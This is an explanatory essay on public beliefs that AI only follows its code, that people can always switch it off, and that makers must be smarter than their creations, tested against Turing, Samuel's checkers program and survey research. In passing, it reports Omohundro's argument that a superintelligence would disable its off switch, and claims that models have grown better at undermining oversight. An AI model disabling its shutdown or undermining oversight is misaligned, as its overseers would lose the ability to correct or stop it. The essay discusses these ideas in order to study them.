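# Public beliefs that creators must stay smarter than what they create

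## Three beliefs about AI and its makers, and how they are studied

Some people see little danger in artificial intelligence (AI) because they believe that humans, who build it, will stay in control of it. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, analyses survey respondents' objections to a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. One American respondent wrote, "It will only do as programed." Another was sure that "humans will always have the ability to program AI." A third, who admitted to not fully understanding the technology, did not see why a computer running a dangerous AI "cannot just be shut off."

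These remarks reflect at least two separate beliefs, and a third often accompanies them. The "just code" belief is that an AI system does only what programmers wrote into it. The belief in guaranteed control is that people will always be able to direct an AI system or switch it off. The belief in the maker's superiority is that a creator must be at least as intelligent as anything it creates.

Of the three beliefs, the maker's superiority is the hardest to find in people's own words. None of the respondents Rethink Priorities quoted stated it. One called AI "a man made creation which should be easy to program", which infers that AI is manageable because people made it, but does not mention intelligence. The nearest remark comes from a 2016 workshop in Birmingham, England, that the polling company Ipsos MORI ran for the Royal Society. A participant said a computer "can never be as big as the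 brain", according to the company's report, *Public Views of Machine Learning* (2017). This compares a machine with a brain, not with its maker. Few polls ask about the maker's superiority directly, and most research on the three beliefs is American.

### How the beliefs come apart

A person can hold any one of these beliefs and reject the others. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), a review of objections to worrying about AI, quotes a sceptic who respects the chess skill of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, but adds that "anyone can pull its plug". Deep Blue's engineers wrote most of its program by hand and could not have beaten the champion themselves, but they could still unplug the computer. Someone could extend this view from chess to every task and believe that AI will outthink its makers but that people will still be able to switch it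 off. That position is coherent, though it may be wrong.

A different combination of the beliefs holds for computer viruses. A virus is just code, since somebody typed every instruction in it, and it is much less intelligent than its author. Yet once copies have spread across the world's computers, nobody, including the author, can stop them all. An earlier review, *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), uses viruses to answer the "just turn it off" objection and classes them as malevolent AIs of very low capability. That label is a stretch, but the argument works even if viruses aren't AI. One such program is enough to show that people can lose control of something even when it is just code and its maker is smarter than it is.

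People can also control a program whose rules no programmer wrote. A spam filter can learn its rules from examples of junk mail, and its owner can still delete it in a second.

Studies of expert opinion also partly separate these beliefs. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, included the statement that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives" and, as a separate item, "We can always just turn off our AI's if they behave badly." The analysis groups both under one outlook, "AI as a tool". This grouping is reasonable as psychology, because someone who accepts one statement may well accept the other. But beliefs that people hold together need not support each other logically, and an argument that changes someone's mind about one may not affect the other.

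### From each belief to "no danger"

None of the three beliefs is about danger, so getting from any of them to "there is nothing to worry about" takes further steps, which people seldom spell out. Rethink Priorities noticed this in a different objection, that AI is not dangerous yet. Many respondents thought this settled the matter, but it does so only if AI will not become dangerous soon, or if people could react in time once it did. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of small steps, and doing the same with these three beliefs reveals the missing premises.

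| Starting belief | Step | Premise that the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's superiority | AI will never be smarter than people | People, and not other AI systems, go on being the makers |
| | So people will keep control of it | Only something smarter than people can escape their control |
| | So there is no danger | Loss of control is the only danger |
| "Just code" | AI will do only what its programmers intend | Programmers foresee everything that their code will do |
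| | So there is no danger | Neither programmers nor users intend harm |
| Guaranteed control | People will stop any AI that misbehaves | They will notice in time, and whoever holds the switch will want to use it |
| | So there is no danger | Harm done before the stop is small or reversible, and nobody puts an obedient AI to bad use |

The middle step in the argument from the maker's superiority looks the weakest. It assumes that people are safe from anything that isn't smarter than they are. Viruses are a counterexample, and so are people, who harm one another despite being no smarter, on average, than other people.

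The premise that loss of control is the only danger fails for a different reason: AI can be dangerous even when people control it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with control impossible or extremely costly to regain. One of Rethink Priorities' respondents thought the extinction risk overblown and worried instead about governments using the technology on their own people, a danger that a perfectly obedient AI would still pose.

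The "just code" argument fails wherever there is a software bug, because a bug is something a programmer wrote but did not intend. A second argument from the same starting point is that a program has no wishes, so it has no reason to hurt anyone. One respondent argued similarly that AI would hardly have a reason to take over because it feels no emotion. This argument assumes that harm requires a motive, but viruses cause harm without one.

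The belief that creators are guaranteed to control their AI is itself disputed. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* cites the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that a superintelligence (an AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks) would probably disable its off switch to complete whatever objective it had. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models have become better at planning and at undermining oversight since January 2025, but that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some members of the public reason from experience. One respondent pointed out that companies already filter illegal and sexual content out of AI responses, and concluded that they "clearly can control exactly what it does". This assumes that a company that can control the outputs it checks can also control everything it doesn't check.

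### Hand-written programs and trained models

The starting assumption of the "just code" belief doesn't fit how developers now make AI. As Ipsos MORI explained to the British public, programmers of traditional software give the computer fixed, step-by-step instructions for solving a problem. In machine learning, the computer finds patterns in data and uses them to work out how to solve the problem.

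Adding 36 and 59 shows the difference. To make a computer do it the schoolbook way, a programmer writes down the rules: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, which gives 95. Each step has its own line, so if the program makes a mistake, the programmer can look for the faulty line.

Nobody wrote such lines for Claude, Anthropic's language model. A language model is an enormous collection of numbers that determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. In the basic stage of training, a program feeds the model text, compares its guess at the next word with the actual next word, and shifts the numbers slightly to make a better guess more likely. After a vast number of these shifts, the model can do many things, including addition. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers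 looked inside a version of Claude and found that it adds using two calculations that run side by side. One estimates the size of the answer, the other works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes carrying the 1 instead.

Anthropic's own staff had to discover the model's method by experiment, much as a biologist would, and the model's account of it was wrong. The company says its developers do not understand how models do most of what they do. The researchers' technique captured only a fraction of the computation, and they needed hours to trace the model's response to even a few dozen words.

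"Just code" is true in the weaker sense that trained models are software. People write the training program, choose and clean the data, and test the result, as FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) stresses in its advice to people who explain AI to the public. At the lowest level the computer still follows instructions, but those instructions specify how to do arithmetic on the model's numbers. What the model does in a given situation depends on those numbers, which no programmer chose one by one. Being software also does not show that AI is safe, since harmless calculators and viruses are both software. Nor does the fact that a model learned its behaviour show that it is smarter than its makers or beyond their control, since a spam filter can learn its behaviour and be neither.

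### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers who study these beliefs usually want more than a yes or no answer. They want to learn a person's mental model of AI, the working picture of how it functions that the person uses to predict what it will do. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) notes that people form these models partly from cultural stories, and that these models shape what they expect, so someone who pictures a tool expects different behaviour than someone who pictures a companion.

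Researchers also study risk perception, which is how likely and how bad a person judges a danger to be, regardless of its actual size. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) uses the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of risk, which combines the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences. Beliefs about AI can affect these two parts separately. Somebody who thinks AI can never match its makers will probably judge a takeover unlikely. Somebody who trusts the off switch can expect AI to misbehave every week and still see little risk, because each episode would be short.

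Of the common methods, only closed poll questions, which offer a fixed set of answers, can show how many people hold a view, and only if the sample resembles the population. But people can give the same answer for different reasons. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants rated their agreement with the claim that once AI systems are sufficiently advanced, "humans may no longer be able to turn them off." A person might disagree because they trust the off switch or because they think no machine will ever get that advanced. Because of the word "may", people can also agree while thinking the outcome very improbable. Similarly, agreement with "AI is a computer process designed by humans", an item in a FrameWorks Institute pilot survey, could reflect the "just code" belief or only the uncontroversial fact that people build AI.

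Open-ended questions let respondents answer in their own words, and researchers then sort the answers into themes. Cheng (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked a nationally representative American sample for metaphors for AI and collected over 12,000 responses in a year, on the grounds that a metaphor captures nuances of a mental model that standard survey ratings miss. Open-ended answers can't give a reliable count of how many people hold a belief, because a person who doesn't mention it may still hold it. Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 people, sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed with the extinction statement, and did not weight the sample to match the population. It also warned that people may not know their own reasons. A respondent who cites the off switch may have already felt unworried and looked for a justification afterwards, in which case refuting the justification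 would not change their view.

Open-ended questions can also reach too few of the people who matter most. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Pew Research Center asked respondents for the main reason they rated AI's risks as high or low. Too few people rated the risks as low for their answers to be analysed, and they are the group in which one would look for these three beliefs.

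Researchers use long interviews to find assumptions that people never state because they take them for granted. They call an assumption of this kind a cultural mindset or cultural model when it is common across a society. For FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating about the Social Implications of AI*, interviewers spoke with 25 Americans for about two hours each in October 2020, and analysts then studied the transcripts for what people left unsaid as well as what they said. They often found conflicting models in one person, with one of them dominant. This finding helps interpret survey responses in which the same person calls AI a mere machine and also fears a takeover. Twenty-five people cannot represent a country statistically. The institute tested for saturation, the point at which new interviews stop turning up new patterns. This test checks whether the list of mindsets is complete, but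 it does not measure how common each one is.

A newer method falls between the survey and the interview. In April 2026, an AI interviewer built by the polling company YouGov asked more than 1,100 American adults up to 12 questions each, basing each follow-up on the previous answer. Human interviewers usually reach far fewer people. But the participants had opted in to chatting with an AI about AI, which probably kept away some of the people who like AI least. YouGov does not present them as nationally representative.

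None of these methods can show that a belief causes anything, so researchers use randomised experiments for that. A common type is the message test, which measures how people's views differ after they see a given message. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three online experiments with 7,867 American adults, which ran between July 2022 and March 2023. Each experiment randomly assigned participants either to read one of several short messages, shown for at least 30 seconds, or to a control group that went straight to the questions. Random assignment makes groups of that size much alike in everything except the message, so the message very probably caused any clear difference in their answers. The institute's pilot survey had no control group. All 250 participants answered nine questions, read one of five definitions of AI and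 answered the same questions again, so some of the change could have come from answering twice.

Even a well-run experiment measures views minutes after people read a message, and any change may fade within days. The experiment may also not show why views changed. If a message about off switches makes people both more confident that AI can be controlled and less worried, the confidence may have calmed them, or the message's reassuring tone may have caused both changes. A simple comparison with the control group cannot show which explanation is right.

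## The argument that a maker must be smarter than what it makes

Survey respondents seldom state the belief in the maker's superiority, but philosophers and engineers have written down most of the reasoning behind it. Assembled from their work, the best version of the argument goes like this:

1. Every ability that a machine has must come from somewhere.
2. It can come only from the machine's makers, because the machine contains nothing that they did not put there.
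3. Makers can put in only abilities that they understand well enough to spell out.
4. Anyone who understands all of a machine's abilities that well is at least as intelligent as the machine.
5. Therefore, a machine's makers are at least as intelligent as the machine.

Under this version, a machine can still be faster and more accurate than its makers, just as a pocket calculator can outperform someone who understands long division perfectly. The "makers" can also be a whole team, so it doesn't matter that no single engineer understands every part of a modern computer. The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the premise that makers must understand an ability before they can produce it is weak.

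### Descartes and Lovelace

The idea that an effect cannot outdo its cause is much older than computers. René Descartes relied on it in the Third Meditation (1641), where he wrote that there must be "as much reality in the efficient and total cause as in its effect" (translation reproduced by SparkNotes). The efficient cause is whatever brings the effect about. Descartes argued that the effect could not get its reality from anywhere else.

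In *Descartes' Causal Principles*, Lee separates this principle from a second one, that the cause of an idea must have at least as much reality as the idea represents. Descartes used the second principle to argue for the existence of God. He found in himself the idea of an infinite, all-knowing being. Because he was finite, he concluded that something infinite must have caused the idea.

Neither principle is about intelligence. Descartes's "reality" has only a few levels: properties of things have the least, finite things have more, and God has the most. An engineer, a computer and a stone are all finite things, so they rank equally, however intelligent they are. Anyone who uses Descartes to argue that a maker must be smarter than what it makes has to replace "reality" with "intelligence". The same kind of substitution fails for many other qualities. A crane lifts loads that its builders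 can't, and a telescope shows its maker things that the naked eye can't see. Intelligence may be different, but anyone who makes the argument has to explain why.

Ada Lovelace offered the beginnings of an explanation in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. In a passage quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism*, she wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform." If a machine works by following orders, somebody must know which orders to give, so the knowledge seems to exist in a person before it exists in the machine. Lovelace added that the Engine could follow an analysis but could not anticipate new truths. On that view, no such machine could discover a theorem people did not already know.

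### Turing's replies

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, answered Lovelace in a 1950 paper on whether machines could think. He agreed that the machines of the 1840s gave her no reason to expect originality, but argued that this did not show originality was impossible. Her own example weakened her case, because the Analytical Engine was universal. With enough storage and speed, it could imitate any other digital machine, including an original one if such a machine could exist.

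Turing then considered a variant of her objection, that a machine can never take people by surprise. Machines surprised him all the time, he wrote, mostly because he had calculated in a hurry. He expected critics to credit such surprises to his own mind, so he also tried to explain why the objection seemed convincing. People wrongly assume, he argued, that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps everything that follows from it. The rules of chess, for example, in a sense determine the best move in every position, but someone who has memorised them may still be a terrible player.

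Turing gave an example from the Manchester computer, where he had set up a small program that replied to any sixteen-digit number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one. The example shows that a machine can baffle people who watch it, but it is weaker than it looks, because the argument for the maker's superiority is about the people who build the machine, and Turing had written this program himself.

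Turing's discussion of learning machines addresses that argument more directly. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that sixty people working at his pace would need fifty years to program a machine that could pass for a human in conversation. He proposed instead writing a much simpler program, comparable to a child's mind, and teaching it. The teacher would "often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so Turing found it strange to say that a machine can only do what people know how to order it to do. He also noted that Lovelace's sentence does not contain the word "only". In 1950 this was mostly a forecast. He had taught one such machine a few things, but considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

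Some critics had tried to prove mathematically that people are superior to machines. Results by Kurt Gödel, Turing and others show that for any digital computer there are yes-or-no questions that it must answer wrongly or not at all. A person who knows these results can pick such a question and know that any definite answer the machine gives is wrong. Turing replied that nobody had proved people free of similar limits, and that the person outwits only one machine at a time, while some other machine might answer the question correctly. The argument also applies to anyone who knows the results, whether or not they made the machine, so it could not show that makers in particular have the advantage.

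Turing suspected that many people deny machines could think because they dislike the consequences. He called this the "heads in the sand" objection: thinking machines would be too dreadful, so let us hope and believe that there can be none. People like to believe that humanity is superior to the rest of creation, he wrote, and they like it best if humanity is *necessarily* superior, because then it cannot lose its commanding position. He thought the feeling might be strongest among intellectuals, who value the power of thinking more than others do. He saw no need to refute the objection and suggested consolation instead. *AI Risk Skepticism* quotes a similar, more recent suggestion from the researcher Seth Baum that superintelligence threatens people's sense of self-worth, and that some may therefore reject even true information about it. Such motives could help explain the belief's appeal,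 but they do not count against the belief, because people can also have self-serving motives for believing something true.

### Wiener against Samuel

Ten years after Turing's paper, two scientists argued the point in the journal *Science*. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began with what he took to be the attitude of "the man in the street", that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He wrote that people often infer from this that a machine must always remain subject to human interference, and so they dismiss its dangers. Wiener rejected all of this, arguing that machines can exceed some of their designers' limits, that some already had, and that this makes them more useful but also more dangerous.

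Wiener's main evidence was a program that played checkers and learned from its games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, it could clearly beat the person who had written it. Wiener concluded that it had escaped its maker's completely effective control. That goes too far, because the author can still turn the program off, as Deep Blue's makers could. He has lost only the ability to foresee its moves or to find better ones.

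Wiener had a better argument for danger, which does not require the machine to be clever. People might understand everything a machine does, but too late, because it works faster than they do. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. By the time its owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier, the unsold bottles may have bankrupted him. Wiener was more cautious about machine intelligence than his thesis might suggest. He expected the brain to remain better than any machine at some level of reasoning for a long time, though that level might keep rising.

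Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written a checkers program of this kind, replied in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* quotes the core of his reply. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from rare malfunctions. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer set. Samuel argued that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines do. Many philosophers take a third position, that human actions have physical causes like everything else and people still have wills of their own.

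Samuel kept to this view. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two years later he came closer than any other leading AI researcher of the period to stating explicitly that the maker is superior. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune*, reported that his program consistently beat him by then. Samuel still maintained that people must be smarter than machines to make machines that appear smarter than people. He argued that teaching a machine to be intelligent seems to take "a higher order of intelligence, or at least of understanding" than the machine's own task does.

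Wiener and Samuel agreed that a program could beat its programmer. They disagreed about whether the programmer had put that skill into it, and settling that requires looking at how the program worked.

### How a checkers program came to beat its author

Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play better than the person who wrote its program. The computer started with the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of board features that might matter. Samuel did not tell the computer whether each feature helped or hurt, or how much it mattered.

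The program chose moves by scoring positions. It measured features such as one side's lead in pieces or freedom to move, multiplied each by a weight, and added up the results. No computer could follow every line of play to the end of the game, so the program looked a few moves ahead, usually at least three, and scored the positions it reached. It then worked backwards, assuming the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the program.

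A small example with invented numbers shows how this produces a move. Suppose the program can play A or B, and the opponent has two possible replies to each. Both sides have equal pieces throughout, so only two features matter: mobility (how many more moves the program has than its opponent) and the program's lead in control of the centre. The programmer guesses that mobility matters more and gives it a weight of 4, against 1 for the centre.

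| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Mobility | Centre | Score with weights 4 and 1 | Score with weights 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | +2 | −1 | 7 | −2 |
| A | Second | +3 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| B | First | −1 | +3 | −1 | 11 |
| B | Second | 0 | +2 | 2 | 8 |

With the programmer's weights, the opponent's best reply to A leaves the program with a score of 7, and the best reply to B leaves it with −1, so the program plays A, as the programmer would.

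Samuel's program learned by changing its weights. It saved the score it gave a position and compared it with the score it got by looking ahead from its next turn. For example, if it scored a position at 7, with mobility adding 8 and the centre subtracting 1, and the later look-ahead gave −3, then the first score was too high. Mobility had raised the score and the centre had lowered it, so mobility should get less weight and the centre more. The real program kept a running record of how well each feature had predicted these corrections, and set the weights from that record.

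After many such corrections, the weights in the example might become 1 for mobility and 4 for the centre. The opponent's best reply to A now leaves the program with −2, and the best reply to B leaves it with 8, so it plays B. If B is in fact the better move, the program has found a move the programmer would have missed. The programmer never had to know that the centre matters more, because that information came from the games.

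Samuel's full program used 16 features at a time, from a list of 38, and replaced those that proved unhelpful. It played against itself as two players, which he called Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. When Alpha had lost several times, usually three, the program made a drastic change to Alpha's scoring, in case small adjustments had led it into a dead end. Over the first 28 games, its play improved from extremely poor to what Samuel's testers called "better-than-average". The learning was erratic, and at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point.

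Samuel deliberately gave his checkers program no standard openings or other human advice on play. He could not have spelled out everything that good players know anyway, because he had tried and failed to define some of the concepts that experts seemed to use. He discovered some of the program's features more or less by accident. His work contradicts the premise that makers can put in only abilities they understand well enough to spell out, because he understood how to make a program improve and did not need to understand the play that resulted.

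Samuel's own explanation, as Burck reported it, was that the machine had no knowledge a person could not have. Its memory, accuracy and speed let it carry out in seconds a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. This is true, but it doesn't show that a maker must be smarter than what it makes. A clerk who had never seen a checkerboard could do the same arithmetic by hand and, given several lifetimes, beat Samuel. Nobody would conclude that the clerk had been good at checkers all along, or that whoever wrote the clerk's instructions must have been better.

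"Nothing comes out which has not been put in" is therefore correct if it means that the program and the games together determine every move, but false if it means that the programmer already knew what the program would learn. Only the second meaning implies that the programmer is at least as good as the program.

After those 28 games, Samuel's program still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* acknowledges that a later version still could not outplay checkers masters. That does not show that a maker must be smarter than what it makes, because Samuel was not a checkers master himself.

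### MacKenzie's complaint and Dennett's answer

People objected to the idea of skill without understanding long before computers. In 1868 Robert Beverley MacKenzie, a critic of Charles Darwin, complained that the theory of evolution replaced a wise creator with "Absolute Ignorance". Its basic principle, he wrote, was that to make a perfect and beautiful machine, "it is not requisite to know how to make it". MacKenzie thought this was so absurd that stating it was enough to refute it.

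The American philosopher Daniel Dennett quoted the passage in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and returned to it in later work. He replied that MacKenzie had described the theory accurately and was wrong only to find it absurd. Natural selection needs living things that copy themselves with small variations, and some of the variants must survive and reproduce more than others. Over enough generations, this produces eyes, wings and brains, although no step requires any knowledge of optics or flight. Dennett called the result "competence without comprehension". He thought Turing had made the same discovery about arithmetic, since a computing machine can do sums perfectly without knowing what a number is.

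Dennett called the opposing intuition the "trickle-down" theory of creation, which holds that it always takes a big, clever thing to make a lesser one. Everyday experience seems to support this, since we see potters make pots but never see a pot make a potter. But a potter shapes the clay by hand and has to know what to do at every stage. Crafts like this are a poor guide to processes in which the maker doesn't direct each step.

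If abilities can arise without anyone understanding them, people can set up a process in which they arise. So if someone objects that evolution is not a maker, it is still hard to see why people who set out to build something could build only what they understand. Turing suggested roughly such a process in 1950. He compared changes in his child machine to mutations and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection, and he expected the experimenter to get results faster than evolution had. The experimenter is an intelligent judge, but judging a game of checkers takes much less skill than playing it, since anyone who knows the rules can tell who won.

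Evolution will not persuade people who reject it, as MacKenzie did. Samuel's program makes the same point and involves no biology.

### A theorem that nobody had proved

In October 1996 EQP, a program William McCune had written at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, proved the Robbins conjecture, which had defeated good mathematicians since the 1930s. *The New York Times* covered the proof that December, and McCune published it in *Solution of the Robbins Problem* (1997). A defender of the maker's superiority might say that checkers is a small game and that Samuel could have done his program's work himself, only more slowly, but that reply is harder to make about the Robbins proof.

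The conjecture concerns Boolean algebra, the rules for combining statements with "and", "or" and "not". In 1933 the American mathematician Edward Huntington showed that all of these rules follow from just three. Under the first two, the order and grouping of statements joined by "or" make no difference. Herbert Robbins, another American mathematician, soon proposed a slightly simpler replacement for the third: for any statements *x* and *y*, "not (not (*x* or *y*) or not (*x* or not *y*))" amounts to *x*. Anyone can check this by trying each combination of true and false, but Huntington, Robbins and the logician Alfred Tarski could not settle whether all the other rules still follow from it and the first two. EQP started from Robbins's three rules and kept deriving new equations from the ones it had. After about eight days it reached one that mathematicians had already shown to be enough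 to derive the other rules. McCune had given it a general method for deriving equations, but not the steps of the proof.

Burck describes an earlier program, built in 1956 by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw, that found a shorter and more elegant proof of a theorem than the one in Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. People already had a proof of that theorem, but in 1996 nobody, including McCune, had a proof to give EQP. EQP's result therefore counts against the argument even if "makers" means all of humanity.

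People can be said to have put the proof in, in the sense that it follows from axioms they wrote down and a computer could in principle find it by listing every possible string of symbols and checking each one. In the same sense, the people who wrote the axioms put in every theorem that later mathematicians have proved from them, but that is no reason to think they were better mathematicians than all their successors.

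### What is left of the argument

Samuel was right that people chose his program's goal and that no amount of play could have changed it. He pointed out that if he had reversed the sign of the piece-lead term, the program would have learned to play "give-away" checkers, getting better at losing its pieces. He also had to write the list of features himself, because he had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own. The developers of today's trained models likewise choose the data, the training procedure and the tests.

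But choosing a task does not require being better at it, and it does not guarantee a good outcome. Wiener imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the makers chose rules for winning the game that differ from what the country actually wants, the machine could find a strategy that wins under those rules and destroys the country.

Samuel allowed one possible exception. He told *Fortune* that people might someday build a machine as complex as the brain, and that it might act independently of them. He thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night, because too little was known about how the brain's cells connect. His 1959 paper had mentioned another route, training a randomly connected network by reward and punishment. He thought this should eventually lead to general-purpose learning machines, but that practical devices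 were a long way off. In his view, the networks of the time fell short of even a flatworm's nervous system. Modern language models descend from this approach. They are not copies of the brain, so they do not quite fit his exception, but their developers did not first have to work out the brain's wiring, the obstacle that had reassured him.

Another objection is that the comparison makes no sense. *AI Risk Skepticism* lists a claim by Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has more than one dimension. Samuel's program supports his point. It was better than Samuel at checkers but could do nothing else, so it makes little sense to ask which was smarter overall. However, if "smarter than humans" is meaningless, so is the claim that humans must be smarter than what they make, and Kelly's objection would undermine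 that claim as well as the fear of superintelligence.

People can also compare intelligence without a single scale. If one player is better than another at chess, checkers and every other game, the first is the better player no matter how much each game counts. In the same way, an AI system that outdid its makers at every intellectual task would be smarter than they are, however the tasks were weighted. The checkers program and EQP do not show that anyone will build such a system, since each surpassed its maker only at a particular task. Someone who believes that makers must be smarter could make the weaker claim that a machine can overtake its makers at any single task but never at all of them together. That may be true, but it would need a new argument, because the original one was supposed to show that a machine could not surpass its maker even at a single task.

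## How the public learned that computers only follow orders, 1946 to 1990

In 1960, Wiener said that "the man in the street" believed nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put into it. Electronic computers had been in the news for only fourteen years by then, and for much of that time newspapers and magazines had suggested nearly the opposite.

In February 1946 the US Army and the University of Pennsylvania showed reporters ENIAC, a room-sized electronic calculator, and journalists were soon calling such machines brains. Edmund Berkeley, a computer consultant, took up the idea in *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think* (1949), the first popular book on electronic computers. *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry* (Ensmenger, 2010) collects some of the press coverage that followed. In 1950 *Time* ran a cover story about a Harvard computer with the question "Can Man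 Build a Superman?" A few years later *Collier's* printed the question "Can a Mechanical Brain Replace You?" Writers at *Fortune* thought computers probably could replace people, at least those who worked in offices.

In *The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine* (1993), C. Dianne Martin argued that exaggerated imagery in the early coverage misled the public about what computers could do, and that belief in the thinking machine weakened in later decades. Headlines are a poor guide to what readers believed, though, because people can enjoy a metaphor without accepting it. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes a cartoon in which a boss shouts, "We don't pay you to think here, Morris!", because the firm has an electronic brain for that. Readers who knew the nickname "electronic brain" could get the joke without believing that computers think.

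The idea that a computer does only what it is told is as old as the rival idea that it is an "electronic brain". In November 1946 Douglas Hartree, a British mathematician with no computers to sell, wrote to *The Times* to object to that term. He argued that the designer and the operator do all the thinking beforehand and the machine follows their instructions exactly. Three years later he quoted Lovelace's remark about the Analytical Engine in a book, but added that it did not rule out building a machine that could think for itself. Many people who later repeated the idea left out that qualification.

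Popular writers often described the computer as both a brain and a tool that follows orders. Halacy (1962) titled one chapter of *Computers* "The Electronic Brain", but his subtitle, *The Machines We Think With*, left the thinking to people. Two years later Burck told readers of *Fortune* that a computer could compare, assess and judge, but only after somebody had told it how in minute detail. Its performance therefore depended on "the intelligence or even genius of its preceptor". By crediting the instructor with whatever the machine achieved, Burck went beyond saying that computers obey and came close to saying that their makers must be smarter than they are. In one science-fiction story covered by *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a character whose people treat a lost computer as a god goes to Earth to study computers. He learns that a computer is not smart, but "the people who build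 it are smart".

### What IBM did

IBM, the largest computer company of the period, tried to calm the public. Ensmenger dates its efforts from the early 1950s and counts the film *Desk Set* (1957) among them. IBM partly sponsored this romantic comedy, lent the equipment on the set and supplied people to operate it. Spencer Tracy plays an efficiency expert who installs a computer in a broadcaster's reference library, where Katharine Hepburn and her fellow librarians expect to lose their jobs to it. The film portrays the computer as simple-minded. When a technician asks it about the island "Curfew" instead of Corfu, it malfunctions, and someone fixes it with a bobby pin.

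One joke in the film works against its reassurance. Penn State recounts that the computer sends dismissal notices to the entire research staff, the head of the network and Tracy's character, who isn't even on the payroll. It does this even though no viewer would think it clever or wilful.

In 2000, Charles Yood, then a doctoral student in history at Penn State, found boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases from the 1950s and 1960s in IBM's corporate archives. According to Penn State, the business-machine industry ran a full-scale public relations campaign, including testimony before Congress, against the idea that electronic brains would destroy jobs. This message differed from "computers only follow orders". An obedient machine can take over a clerk's work as easily as a thinking one can, so companies that wanted to reassure clerks had to talk about employment. A 1961 government study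 of 20 companies found that only nine of the 2,800 employees affected by a new computer had been laid off. Yood considers the figure a bit misleading, because some firms moved people to other departments and relied on marriage and pregnancy to reduce the number of women they employed.

### The story about the salesmen

According to histories of AI, IBM feared that intelligent programs would frighten its customers, so it backed away from AI and promoted the idea that computers do only what people tell them. Two of the best-known histories of the field, by Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, include versions of this story. McCorduck devotes part of a chapter of *Machines Who Think* (1979) to why chess and checkers programs made IBM "so nervous".

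Forty years later, McCorduck (2019) wrote in *This Could Be Important* that she had first heard it from Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program. The usual story, she wrote, was that IBM's head, Thomas J. Watson Sr., worried that loose talk about intelligent computers would scare customers away. Samuel worked at IBM, so he was well placed to know its mood. He was also one of the best-known advocates of the view that computers only follow orders, and he defended it for years as his own opinion. He might have picked it up from the company, or the company from him, or each might have arrived at it separately. Samuel's former colleagues at Stanford also told a story that casts doubt on Watson's worry, in which Watson predicted that a demonstration of the checkers program would raise IBM's share price.

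The story has become more dramatic in retelling. Rozek (2014), in *Old Hephaestus Had A Bot, A.I.A.I.O*, a column for users of IBM machines, begins with the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI got its name. In this version, the participants announce that machines will be able to do any human work within 20 years. Orders for the IBM 701 computer stop coming in, IBM suspends its AI research, and its salesmen tell customers that "computers can only do what we program them to do."

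Rozek gives no source, and the dates do not fit. IBM had withdrawn the 701 from sale in 1954. The 20-year prediction comes from Herbert Simon's writings of the 1960s. IBM's research journal published Samuel's checkers paper in 1959, three years after the research had supposedly stopped. Watson could not have reacted to the conference, because he died in June 1956, just as it was starting.

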